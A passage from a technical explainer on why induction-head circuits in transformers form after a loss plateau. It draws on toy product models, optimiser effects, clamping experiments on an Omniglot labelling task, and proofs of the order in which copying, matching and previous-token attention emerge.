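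Jermyn and Shlegeris also applied the idea to one attention head, as a combination of four matrices:

$$\tilde H = (\tilde A \tilde B) \otimes (\tilde C \tilde D).$$

One pair of matrices determines where the head reads, and the other determines what it moves. The loss is the squared distance from a target head. The gradient term that trains $\tilde A$ is proportional to the overlap between $\tilde C \tilde D$ and its target. At the start this overlap is close to zero and can be negative, and when it is negative, the term pushes $\tilde A$ away from the target. It helps that reversing the signs of any two matrices leaves the head unchanged, so there are many equivalent solutions, and one of them is probably not far from the starting point. With rank-two matrices, the loss plateaued and then dropped.

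This toy model omits softmax and uses an artificial loss, but it suggests that mutually dependent parts within a single head can be enough to produce a plateau. This may explain why one-layer models with smeared keys still changed abruptly.

### Three vectors, and the effect of fixing two of them

Singh and colleagues extended the matrix toy to three learned vectors, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j,k} \bigl(a_i^{*} b_j^{*} c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\bigr)^2 ,$$

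where the stars mark the targets. Trained together, the vectors produced a long plateau and a sudden drop. When the team held $c$ at its target value throughout training, learning was faster but still had a plateau. When they held both $b$ and $c$ there, the loss followed a plain exponential curve, steepest at the start. The reason is visible in the formula: with two vectors fixed, the output is a fixed multiple of $a$, and the gradient no longer depends on anything else that is still being learned.

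They also proved that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, and the proof shows why three parts are so much slower than two. With two vectors, the loss near zero curves downward in some directions, so a small displacement grows exponentially. With three, all the second derivatives are also zero at that point. Moving a distance $\varepsilon$ in the best direction lowers the loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^3$, so the surface around the saddle is much flatter.

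The toy model shows that saved snapshots of ordinary training can be misleading about how one part of a circuit learns by itself. Singh and colleagues took each snapshot, replaced $b$ and $c$ with their target values, and computed the loss to see how much $a$ had learned. This measure also jumped suddenly, although $a$ learns smoothly when $b$ and $c$ are fixed at those values from the beginning. In ordinary training, $b$ and $c$ have already delayed $a$'s learning by the time a snapshot is saved, so replacing them afterwards cannot remove the delay.

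### Where real training departs from the toys

The squared loss makes the algebra easier, but language models train on the loss $-\log p$, also called cross-entropy. The saddle appears with either loss because, by the chain rule, any smooth loss that depends only on the product gives each part a slope with all the other strengths as factors. The rest of the curve can change. When Jermyn reran the matrix toy with cross-entropy, the loss had two plateaus at rank two and did not easily reach zero at rank 10, while the full-rank case changed little. These were quick experiments with few runs.

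Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, can do more than lengthen the plateau. Adding a decay rate $\lambda$ to the product model gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^{k-1}\,\bigl(1 - a^k\bigr) - \lambda a .$$

Two weak parts still grow if $\lambda$ is below 1. Three weak parts grow only if their strength is above roughly $\lambda$, so three parts that start at 0.01 shrink to zero when $\lambda$ is 0.02. For three or more parts, even slight decay turns the saddle into a shallow local minimum. In a real network, the outcome would depend on how the decay rate compares with the benefit of the finished mechanism.

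The largest correction to this account comes from the optimiser. Most developers train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) studies products of parameters like those above under sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. Under sign descent, every part in the product model grows at a constant rate and goes from 0.01 to 0.9 in 0.89 time units, however many parts there are, so the delays of 100 and 5,000 disappear. The loss curve still starts flat. With four parts, about half of that time passes before the loss has fallen by a tenth.

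Jacobs and colleagues confirmed the faster escape in a regression task with three factors. They also fine-tuned ResNet-18, an image classifier, on small photographs. With a small step size, plain gradient descent reached 19 percent accuracy and Adam reached 95. A larger, tuned step size brought plain gradient descent to 94 percent, so much of its difficulty was slow training. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (2024) compares gradient descent, sign descent and Adam on a small transformer. After about 600 steps, the attention weights had almost settled under sign descent and Adam, but had only begun to move from their starting value of one half under gradient descent.

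Adam is not exactly sign descent, and the difference matters most on a plateau. Each step uses a small random sample of the data, so a weight's gradient includes noise. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, and if the noise is much larger than the consistent push towards the mechanism, that size is mostly noise. The push then stays small and some of the delay returns. In some runs of the full-rank matrix toy, Adam even produced a plateau where plain gradient descent had none. The waiting times in the table are therefore a poor guide to the number of steps a language model needs. The dependence of each slope on the other parts is more likely to carry over to language models.

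### A plateau is weak evidence of co-dependence

Plateaus can also have causes other than mutually dependent parts. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier work that traced some plateaus to redundant hidden units. In those cases, training slows because several units do the same thing and have not yet specialised.

Softmax can also produce a plateau and then a sharp drop when only one part is left to learn. Suppose a head already copies perfectly but spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 positions. The slope of the loss with respect to the right position's score is proportional to $A(1 - A)$, where $A$ is the share of attention that position receives. This product is about 0.001 at first and grows as the score rises, so the loss stays flat and then drops.

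A smooth curve doesn't show that parts are independent, since the full-rank matrix toy model has mutually dependent parts and no plateau. A better test is to supply one finished part and train the rest. In the product model with three parts, fixing one at full strength cuts the total time from 100 units to 5.3, and fixing two cuts it to 2.3 and removes the plateau. If the plateau had come only from a part that was slow to learn on its own, it would remain after the other parts were supplied.

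## Training with one part supplied: the clamping experiments

In the product model, supplying one finished part and training the rest shows whether the parts were slowing each other's learning. Singh and colleagues did this with the parts of a real induction circuit. They used small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers, trained on a labelling task instead of text. An ordinary training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so the team could try many interventions and repeat the main ones from five different initialisations.

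### A task that requires induction

Each input is an image, its label, a second image, its label, and a query image. The images are handwritten characters from the public Omniglot collection, and the query shows the same character as one of the first two images. The model has to output that character's label. If letters stand for images and digits for labels, a typical input is A 0 B 1 A, and the right answer is 0. The labels are assigned at random in every sequence, so the model cannot store the answers in its weights.

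The standard version had 50 characters, one image of each, and five labels. An image classifier with fixed weights turned the images into vectors, so the transformer did not have to learn to process images. The transformer had eight heads in each layer, and only its final prediction counted towards the loss.

Random guessing among five labels gives 20 percent accuracy and a loss of $\log 5$, about 1.6. The model soon did better than that, then stalled at 50 percent accuracy and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69, where it gave roughly equal probability to the two labels in the sequence. It used the context to narrow down the labels, but not to work out which label went with the query. Then the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent, as second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label more than the other one. The finished model also handled new characters and pairs of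 labels that had never occurred together in training, so it had not simply memorised its 78,400 training sequences.

The plateau appeared even though the team trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent.

### Five computations and how to fix them

Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. The same head copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream.
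3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. The second-layer head matches its query to the key with the same identity.
5. The second-layer head copies the label it attends to into the output.

The third computation is part of both the match step, where it reads the right queries and keys, and the copy step, where it reads the right values.

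Clamping a computation means replacing its result with the ideal one on every input throughout training, while gradient descent updates everything else. The idea comes from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control neurons with light.

The simplest way to supply a finished first layer would be to take its weights from a trained network and freeze them. The team tried this and found that the new network learned much faster when the trained network had started from the same initialisation. A first-layer head can write its output in many different directions of the residual stream, and the initial weights seem to influence which it uses. A second layer with a different initialisation then has to learn to read from directions that don't match its own initial weights. To avoid this problem, the team fixed activations instead of weights. Activations are the vectors and attention patterns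 that the network computes on each input.

### The result of each clamp

These runs used only one second-layer head, the strongest in the full model, so that no other head could take over its work.

| What the team supplied | What the model still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five computations | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Computations 2 to 5 | Much the same |
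| The whole first layer | Reading, matching and copying in the second layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The whole match | The copy | Smooth exponential decline |
| The copy | The first layer and the match | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and the copy | Matching queries to keys | Close to a smooth exponential decline |

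The unit is probably training sequences rather than weight updates, because a full run used about a million sequences in batches of 32, or only about 31,000 updates.

Giving a first-layer head perfect attention to the previous token did little by itself, because the head still had to learn to output information about that token and the second layer had to learn to use it. Supplying the same pattern to several first-layer heads made little further difference, but supplying it to all eight slowed learning severely. The team suspects that some first-layer heads normally help with copying. In support of this, the trained network's accuracy fell to 34 percent when the team removed the five first-layer heads that were not previous-token heads but kept the second layer's attention patterns unchanged.

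To supply the whole first layer, the team ran the second layer twice. For the input A 0 B 1 A, the first run computed the attention pattern from A A 0 B A, in which each of the three middle items is replaced by the one before it. The second run applied that pattern to the original sequence. The drop became much shorter, which fits the earlier finding that smeared keys make induction heads form sooner. However, some of the speed-up may come from the clamp keeping the marks it supplies apart from the original tokens, whereas an ordinary second layer has to separate the two within one vector. The plateau that remained is stronger evidence because it occurred even in this easier problem.

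The shorter drop also differs from the product model, where supplying a part shortens the wait but barely changes the drop. The model represents each part as a single number, which is evidently too simple to predict the shape of the curve, since real parts are matrices with many components.

With the match supplied, the second-layer head gave all its attention to the correct label from the start. The loss fell fastest at the beginning and had no plateau. This would not have been visible in saved snapshots of ordinary training, because when the team gave each snapshot a perfect attention pattern and measured the loss, the copy step seemed to appear suddenly, as one vector did in the three-vector toy model.

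The team supplied the copying step by using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the model's output scores and ruling out all other labels. The model therefore started roughly where ordinary training stalls, guessing between the two labels. Training still plateaued briefly, but the plateau nearly disappeared when the team also supplied the first layer.

### Three parts in two heads

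Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden drop comes mainly from three interacting parts: marking each position with the previous token, matching, and copying. Supplying a perfect first layer did not remove the plateau, as it should have if the usual explanation, that two heads depend on each other, were complete. The plateau remained because the induction head itself has to learn both matching and copying, and each depends on the other. Earlier work had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy. Copying is easy to learn once attention is in the right place, but early in ordinary training it is not.

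The evidence for the three parts is uneven. None of the clamps left only the first layer to learn, so the claim that marking is a single part rests on comparing runs in which other things were also missing. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later came closer to isolating the first layer in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They supplied a trained second layer on a version of the task with 12,800 characters, and a long plateau gave way to rapid learning. The smeared-key experiment did not test this direction.

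The copy step may also have dependent pieces of its own, since it multiplies several matrices together. It could have them without showing a plateau, like the full-rank matrix toy. The safest reading of "three" is the number of parts that visibly delayed each other in this network.

Muşat and colleagues arrived at the same number in their simplified transformer, which has only 19 trainable parameters. When they trained only the three that describe the finished circuit, the induction head formed slightly sooner than when they trained all 19, so it did not need the other 16 to start forming. Their architecture automatically stores whatever a head attends to in a separate slot, so the model does not have to learn the second of the five computations.

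Singh and colleagues tested how good one part must be before another can learn from it by supplying an imperfect match. They measured its strength as the attention on the correct label minus the attention on the wrong one, so attention shares of 0.7 and 0.3 give a strength of 0.4. As they lowered the strength from 1, the smooth decline became slower, and the ordinary plateau and drop returned only as the strength approached zero. A mediocre match therefore still helps the model learn to copy. At zero, the model did not use the clamped head and learned with the others, which were active in this experiment. Even a head that attended only to the wrong label allowed smooth learning, because the model learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

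The opposite intervention is to withhold a part for a while. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained a simplified two-layer transformer on artificial text in which certain characters were always followed by the same character within a sequence, but by a new one in the next sequence. They froze different matrices for the first 300 training steps. While the matrix responsible for copying was frozen, the matrices that control attention learned nothing useful. But the copying matrix learned the right associations even while attention was still spread almost evenly over the text, although the model's predictions remained poor. The matching step was also easier to learn with the first layer frozen than the first layer was with the matching step frozen. The copy step thus depends less on the other two parts than they depend on it.

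### More characters slow the match, more labels slow the copy

If the three parts are real, it should be possible to slow one without affecting another by changing the data. Singh and colleagues varied the number of characters and the number of labels. In ordinary training, increasing either one delayed the drop in loss, but the reason was not clear from the loss curves.

The clamped runs showed that adding characters and adding labels slow different parts of the circuit. Adding characters slowed learning of the match but not the copy, probably because the head needs more precise queries and keys to tell more characters apart. Adding labels made the copy much slower to learn, because the head has more labels to reproduce correctly, but did not slow the match. When the team supplied only the first layer and treated the induction head as one unit, both changes slowed its formation, so dividing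 the circuit by heads would have missed the difference. The pattern held for most of the five initialisations, though in some ordinary runs the model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10.

Bietti and colleagues saw something similar in their artificial text. When few characters had special successors, or only rare ones did, the copying matrix seemed to learn more slowly. When the special characters changed from sequence to sequence, the delay seemed to come from the attention matrices. They inferred this by tracking the matrices during training, without clamping anything, so the evidence is weaker, but it comes from a different task and model.

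Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary, which fits more text into the same number of tokens, might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder to learn. They did not test this on text.

### Spare heads

The clamped runs used a single second-layer head, but in the full model all eight developed some induction behaviour. Removing any one of the seven weaker heads from the finished model had almost no effect, and removing the strongest lowered accuracy only to about 98 percent. One could conclude from these results that no individual head matters much.

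The team then did the reverse, keeping one second-layer head and removing the other seven. The strongest head reached about 98 percent alone, and several others also did well. Because the heads' outputs are summed, the weaker heads can jointly make up for the loss of the strongest. Removing one head at a time therefore hides what each contributes.

The first layer also had spare heads. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and the strongest induction head could work with any of them. One of the three could also work with two other induction heads, and another could work with one other. When the team removed the previous-token heads one at a time, only one seemed important.

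These spare heads also affected the speed of learning. The team trained the model eight times from the same initial weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full set did. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full model. Adding any one other head to it brought the loss curve close to that of all eight.

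Although the jobs depend on one another, no head needs one particular head in the other layer. Eight heads in each layer make 64 possible pairs, and gradient descent can build on whichever pair starts out best. With so many candidates, the timing should also depend less on luck, which may be one reason it varied so little between random seeds in language models.

Language models trained on text also have backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) documents cases where removing one attention layer causes another to compensate. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables components during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured partial compensation for many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B and other models.

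The effect can reverse the ranking of a model's heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) studied how the language model GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. On the standard removal score, the heads that normally supply the name scored 0.14 and their backups scored 0.74. When the team also held later components at their original values, which kept those components from compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

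### Would the result hold for language models?

Because clamping intervenes directly in training, there is little doubt that supplying a part caused the change in the small model's loss curve. It is less certain whether large models trained on text would respond the same way.

The ideal attention pattern is easy to define in the labelling task because there is exactly one right place to attend. In ordinary text, different words may have followed earlier uses of the same word, and an induction head may do better by matching several words. Clamping a language model to match single words could then supply a part that its own training would not build. Some models may also find the right position by a different method. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of induction heads that locate the earlier token and shift its position code forward by one. Even perfect previous-token marks would not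 help such a head.

The labelling task also rewards the model only for giving the right label. In predicting text, copying words or recording which word came before is useful for many other reasons. If a language model learns one part of the circuit for one of those reasons, the other parts will be delayed less than they were here.

It is also unclear which head to clamp. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in three language models of about a billion active weights each. The circuit formed early in training, but of all the heads that belonged to it either at formation or at the end of training, only about a third belonged at both times. Fixing one head's role throughout training would prevent this turnover.

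Training-time experiments on larger models have so far been less precise. Şahin and colleagues changed which tokens counted towards the loss. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used a penalty to suppress specialised heads. Both methods can prevent a circuit from forming, but neither supplies one of its parts.

The nearest large-scale equivalent is an architectural change in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which lets each head mix the previous position's keys and values into the current ones. On artificial induction data, one such layer learned much faster than two ordinary layers. The paper also reports better performance or faster learning in text models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion weights. These results are encouraging, but the change affects both keys and values and can help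 with more than induction, so the gain cannot be attributed to supplying one missing part.

Testing this directly with a clamped training run could take less compute than evaluating saved snapshots. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as evaluating a snapshot on the same data, but the separate parts learn much faster than the whole circuit, so the clamped run could be short.

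## Where the first gradient comes from when no part has formed

The clamping experiments show how one part learns when another is already in place, but not how learning starts in a network that cannot yet mark, match or copy. Nanda suggested three explanations in 2022.

- **Faint circuits.** A random network already contains weak fragments of many possible circuits. Gradient descent strengthens the fragments that lower the loss and suppresses the rest.
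- **A random walk.** The weights drift until they happen to contain a half-formed version of both heads, and gradient descent then completes it.
- **A part that is useful by itself.** Biologists explain the eye this way: a light-sensitive membrane helped animals before there was a lens. One head might likewise lower the loss alone, and the other could then build on it.

### A test on random tokens

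Nanda tested the last explanation by training a two-layer attention-only transformer on random tokens with one repeated stretch. For example, 8 3 1 9 occurs twice in the sequence 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5, and the model has to predict the second occurrence. Here, a previous-token head can lower the loss only if a later head uses the information it writes to match tokens. The model still formed an induction circuit, after the loss plateaued and then dropped sharply.

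This shows that the circuit can form without a previous-token head first being useful for something else, such as recognising common word pairs. Such earlier usefulness may still help, since Aoyama and colleagues found no strong prefix-matching heads when they removed the ordinary link between neighbouring tokens from their synthetic data.

The test does not fully rule out a useful first part. Nanda treated the induction head as a single unit that cannot work without marks, but the head has to learn both matching and copying. In his task, the right answer always occurs earlier in the sequence, so a head that copies from the context without matching should do slightly better than chance.

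Nanda doubted that a random walk could be enough, because working induction circuits occupy a tiny region of the space of possible weights. Aoyama and colleagues later found consistent timing across random seeds, which also counts against a random walk. Nanda expected faint circuits to be most of the explanation. A head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous one, which might be enough to make a crude induction head slightly useful. Muşat and colleagues later proved a version of this idea in a model where every weight starts at zero.

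### From thousands of weights to three

Their labelling task resembles the one in the clamping experiments, but with $N$ item-label pairs before the query. Items, labels and position codes are new random vectors in every sequence. Each label's position code is a fixed rearrangement of its item's code, so an attention head can learn which item belongs to which label.

With vectors of 32 entries, the model has 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes them along only 19 directions. Their proof uses the symmetry of the data. Rotating all the items and labels in the same way leaves the task statistically the same, so the rotation must also leave the average gradient unchanged. To have this property, a block of weights that compares items or labels with each other must be a multiple of the identity matrix, so one number describes it. A block that compares position codes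 needs two numbers, one of them for the fixed rearrangement. Of the 19 numbers, 3 describe the first attention layer, 12 the second and 4 the output.

Three of the 19 grew much larger than the others during training, and these three describe the finished circuit. They are the copy strength $c$, the match strength $m$ and the strength of previous-token attention, $a$. All three start at zero, and in the product model described earlier they would stay there. Here the circuit forms anyway, because softmax gives equal scores equal weights, so an untrained head with zero scores still returns the average over every position it can attend to. The naive argument that no gradient points towards the circuit depends on the mistaken assumption that an untrained head does nothing.

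### Copying pays at once

At the start, the second head returns the average of the $2N$ items and labels in the context. The right label is one of them, so it makes up $1/(2N)$ of the average. Outputting a little of this average is better than outputting nothing, and it requires neither marks nor matching. While attention is even, the copy strength follows

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{1-c}{N}.$$

One unit of time is again $1/\eta$ training steps. The slope is steepest at the start, so copying has no plateau, and $c$ reaches one half after about $0.7N$ time units.

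The loss in this model is the squared distance between the output and the right label, and it starts at 1. Copying the average lowers it only to $1 - 1/(2N)$ with $N$ pairs, or 0.83 for three pairs and 0.97 for sixteen. The first part of the circuit could therefore form with little visible change in the loss curve.

### A faint trace makes matching pay

Once the model copies, attending more to the right label lowers its loss. The second head needs a signal to find that label, and the untrained first head provides a weak one. The first head averages over earlier positions, so the average it stores at each label includes the item just before it.

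The exact shares depend on the attention mask, which sets the positions a head can see. In most transformers, a position can attend to itself and to earlier ones. Muşat and colleagues used a mask that excludes the position itself, which simplifies the proof. With three pairs and even attention, each item then makes up the following share of what the first head stores at each label.

| Item | At label 1 | At label 2 | At label 3 |
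|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |

Label 1 can attend only to item 1, label 2 to three earlier positions, and label 3 to five. With a standard mask, item 1's shares at the three labels would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/6. Under either mask, each item has its largest share at its own label, because later labels average over more positions and earlier labels cannot attend to the item.

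A crude match therefore already points in the right direction. While attention is even, the loss in this model gives the match strength the slope

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\,\bigl(\text{trace at the right label} - \text{average trace in the context}\bigr),$$

where the trace is the queried item's share of what the first head has stored at a position. In the three-pair example, the difference in brackets is 0.62 if the query is item 1, 0.20 if it is item 2 and 0.17 if it is item 3. It is positive in every case, so matching pays whichever item the query repeats. The factor $c$ shows why matching has to wait for copying: better attention cannot improve the output if the model ignores what the head retrieves.

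The proof covers the case where the query is always the last item. The difference is then $1/(2N)$, and the slope becomes

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c}{2N^2}.$$

Averaging weakens the signal twice, because the first head mixes the relevant item with about $2N$ other vectors and the second head does the same to the right label. Only the second dilution affects copying, so copying takes time proportional to $N$, while matching takes time proportional to $N^2$.

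### Previous-token attention comes last

Raising $a$ makes each label attend more to its own item, which sharpens the marks. Sharper marks are useless to a second head that does not match on them, so the slope for $a$ is exactly zero while $m$ is zero. For long contexts it is close to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = m\,\frac{dm}{dt}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \approx \tfrac{1}{2} m^2 .$$

When $m$ is 0.1, $a$ is only about 0.005, but it rises to about 0.5 by the time $m$ reaches 1. The two then accelerate each other, because the trace that drives matching grows in proportion to $e^a$. Muşat and colleagues describe the gradient for previous-token attention as very strong once the other two parts exist. In their equations, it overtakes the gradient for matching only after $m$ passes about 1, and previous-token attention is the fastest-growing attention strength from then on.

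The parts form in this order because the gradient for a part depends on the parts that use its output. Better marks from the first layer can't lower the loss until something reads them. The finished circuit runs in the opposite order, with the second layer using the first layer's output.

### Ten times the pairs, about a hundred times the wait

Muşat and colleagues say that a part has emerged when its strength first reaches one half. They proved that, for large enough $N$, copying always emerges first, then matching, then previous-token attention. Copying takes time proportional to $N$, and the other two take time proportional to $N^2$. Approximate solutions of the equations give the constants, which the theorem does not.

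| Part reaching one half | 10 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 7 | 69 |
| Matching | 105 | 9,700 |
| Previous-token attention | 180 | 17,200 |

With ten times as many pairs, the whole circuit takes about 95 times as long to form. The ratio approaches 100 in longer contexts, where the time spent learning to copy becomes negligible. When the team trained the three-parameter model with different numbers of pairs, the measured times also followed a quadratic curve. In these runs, they used a threshold of 0.1 for matching and previous-token attention, which separates the two more clearly.

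A part can reach a strength of one half, and so emerge in the theorem's sense, before it works well and while the loss curve still looks flat. With ten pairs, the loss is about 0.94 when the last of the three parts reaches that strength. It stays above 0.9 for roughly another 50 time units and then halves within about 15.

Aoyama and colleagues found that language models needed fewer updates to form induction heads when trained on longer sequences, although the quadratic law might seem to predict that they would need many more. That law comes from the labelling task, where a longer sequence adds more wrong candidates but still contains only one prediction that counts. In ordinary text, the model predicts every token, and a longer sequence also contains more repetition to learn from. The quadratic law is less likely to carry over to language models than the broader finding that the first useful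 signal gets weaker when an untrained head has to average over more irrelevant material.

### The same order in text-like data

Bietti and colleagues had already found, in a less artificial setting, that copying is learned first, then matching, then previous-token attention. Their artificial text follows the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that the successors of the trigger characters change from sequence to sequence. The evidence for the order comes from the freezing experiments described above.

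They also proved that three gradient steps are enough to build the circuit in a simplified version of their model. The first step changes only the copying matrix, the second only the weights that match, and the third only the weights that attend to the previous token.

The first step shows how copying can come out of an average. Suppose all answers are equally common and the copying matrix starts at zero. One gradient step then changes it by an amount proportional to

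$$\sum_k u_k\,(\mu_k - \bar\mu)^\top .$$

Here $u_k$ is the code that raises the probability of token $k$, $\mu_k$ is the average input to the matrix when $k$ is the right answer, and $\bar\mu$ is its average input overall. With even attention, the input is an equal mix of all the tokens so far. When a trigger occurs for the second time, its successor is certain to be in that mix, while other tokens are no more common than usual. The other tokens therefore mostly cancel in $\mu_k - \bar\mu$, which points mainly towards token $k$. As a result, the matrix learns to raise the probability of $k$ when $k$ is in the context.

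The second step uses these associations to find which attention scores would bring more of the right successor into the blend. The third does the same for the scores that would improve the marks. The theorem shows that each gradient contains the necessary information, but not that ordinary training would follow this order, because the team chose which matrix to train at each step. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and codes long enough to be almost perpendicular.

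The team's experiments partly fill this gap. When they trained everything together, the model learned ordinary letter pairs first. The copying matrix also improved early, but it had little effect on the predictions that needed context until the attention weights improved too. Training the two attention layers together seemed to work better than training either one first, perhaps because each improves the other's gradient.

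Previous-token attention became accurate for the first 64 positions in the sequence much sooner than for later ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest this is because the model needs to mark only one earlier occurrence of each trigger, and the first is usually near the beginning, so the gradient does little to improve marks at later positions.

### When averaging the context gives no clue

Copying can start first only if the average of the context contains information about the answer. *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) examines a case where it does not. The task was again to label a query from item-label pairs, but the labels came from a fixed set. The standard version used 32 labels, with 8 pairs in each sequence. A small network with two attention layers and an MLP classifier learned the task in two stages.

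In the first stage, the model slowly learned to pick one of the labels in the context at random, raising accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The first attention layer still attended evenly to all earlier positions. Accuracy then rose abruptly as the first layer began to attend to the previous position and the second to the correct label. The model that Singh and colleagues studied similarly stalled at choosing between the two labels in its context.

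Reddy explained the two stages with a formula containing three strengths that play the same roles as $a$, $m$ and $c$. If there are $K$ labels in total and $N$ in the context, the loss is

$$\log\!\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (K-N)\,e^{-z'}\right),$$

with

$$z = c\,\frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}, \qquad z' = c\,\frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^a}{e^a + N}.$$

The quantity $z$ is the right label's lead over the other labels in the context, and $z'$ is its lead over labels that are absent. Before any matching, $y$ is zero, so $z$ is zero however well the model copies. But $z'$ is $c/(2N+1)$, so copying immediately helps to rule out absent labels. The downhill slope for copying at the start is

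$$\frac{K-N}{K\,(2N+1)},$$

which is about 0.044 with 32 labels and 8 pairs.

If every possible label is in the context, $K$ equals $N$ and the slope is zero. Averaging then gives no information about the correct label, and the starting point is the kind of saddle that the naive argument assumes. Reddy tested this with 8 labels and 8 pairs in a reduced version of the network. Only two of six runs formed the circuit, while the other four slowly settled on a poor solution. The full network also learned the task reliably only when some labels were absent from the context and could be ruled out.

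The formula suggests why some runs failed. Near the saddle, the loss falls whether matching and copying both become positive or both become negative. In the negative case, the query attends less to the right label, and the output lowers the score of whatever the query attends to. Two negative strengths work as well as two positive ones in the product model, but not here, because softmax cannot reduce attention to the right label below zero. The right label therefore gains only a small lead.

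Reddy's experiments also suggest that the useful early learning happens in the output stage, which learns to turn a label from the context into a prediction. Removing the chance to rule out labels absent from the context disrupted the abrupt change. During the slow stage, the second head also learned to attend to labels in general more than to items, which might have prepared it to find the correct label, but the abrupt change still happened when Reddy prevented the reduced model from learning this preference.

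Some language models may start with part of this preparation done, because they use the same matrix to encode input tokens and to produce output probabilities (weight tying). Reddy suggests that weight tying could make the slow stage unnecessary, because the codes that copying needs would be aligned from the start. Models trained on text may not learn the three parts in the same order, since each part can also improve predictions on text for other reasons.

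### What the staged proofs add

Other proofs of induction head formation cover richer data but train the layers one after another or give the model some of the parts in advance. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) studied sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token. The probabilities linking the two change from sequence to sequence, so the model must estimate them from the context. When each token depends on the one just before it, the solution is an induction head that averages over all earlier matches.

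One proof covers a model that has copying built in and starts the match at a small positive strength. The first layer is trained and then frozen before the second is trained. The result is that, for long sequences, the loss comes close to its minimum and the first layer attends almost entirely to the right position.

Their proof explains how the first layer comes to attend to that position rather than the many others available, a selection that the three-parameter model does not involve. The gradient towards attending to an earlier token depends on how much information that token carries about the current one. The current token's immediate source carries more than any token further back, because those tokens can influence the current one only through that source. Attention to the source therefore grows fastest.

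In this proof, previous-token attention forms before strong matching, the reverse of the order that Muşat and colleagues derived. The results do not conflict, because Nichani and colleagues imposed their order by training in stages. The first layer's gradient is proportional to the small match strength they supplied, so if that strength were zero, their first stage would have no gradient either. When they trained networks without these stages, the same pattern of weights appeared.

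In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to tokens that depend on several earlier ones. Their model first learns which earlier positions matter, then sharpens the first layer's attention to them, and finally strengthens the match. Copying is again built in, and each first-layer head starts with a clear preference for a different position. They trained the stages separately to simplify the math, but report similar results when everything trains together. They expect the stages to separate on their own because the first converges exponentially fast and the last only logarithmically.

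Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, analysed a task in which one part of the answer depends only on the last few tokens and the other requires an induction head. They proved that training goes through four phases: the model partly learns the local pattern, stalls on induction, forms the induction head abruptly and then converges. They attribute the delay partly to the attention weights, which affect the output through products of more parameters, and partly to how much each part of the answer contributes to the target. Muşat and colleagues group this analysis with the work on layers trained in stages.

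### How far the zero-start proof reaches

The proof by Muşat and colleagues covers training all three parts at once, with none supplied in advance, so it explains the first gradient more directly than the staged proofs do. It relies on other idealisations, some of which matter more than others.

The analysis uses the exact gradient over all possible data, whereas real training estimates the gradient from small batches. In a context with 100 pairs, the first slope for matching is at most 0.00005, so noise in that estimate could easily hide it for a while. The predicted weights did appear in the team's experiments, which used ordinary batches of a few hundred sequences and shorter contexts.

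The timing proof also assumes that all items, labels and position codes are exactly perpendicular, so a trace of one item never resembles another item. This requires vectors with at least $2N$ entries. The experiments that identified the three important parameters used random vectors, which overlap slightly, so the circuit itself does not need exactly perpendicular vectors.

Fixing the query to the last item simplifies the algebra because only the correct label then carries any trace of that item. The model can't use this as a shortcut because the random position codes don't reveal which pair is last. In the three-pair example, matching has its weakest initial slope when the query is the last item, so varying the query would strengthen the first signal.

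The assumption that weights start at zero needs the most care, because the model represents each head's queries and keys with one merged matrix, while an ordinary head multiplies two separate matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. If both were exactly zero, neither would have a gradient, and the head would stay at a saddle point no matter how informative the average of the context was. Real networks avoid this by starting with small random weights.

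Suppose the loss would fall if the merged matrix moved in some direction $G$. With a random $W_K$, the gradient for $W_Q$ moves the merged matrix partly along $G$ and never against it. Random weights therefore let learning start even if they contain no part of an induction circuit. The direction $G$ comes from the even averaging of an untrained head.

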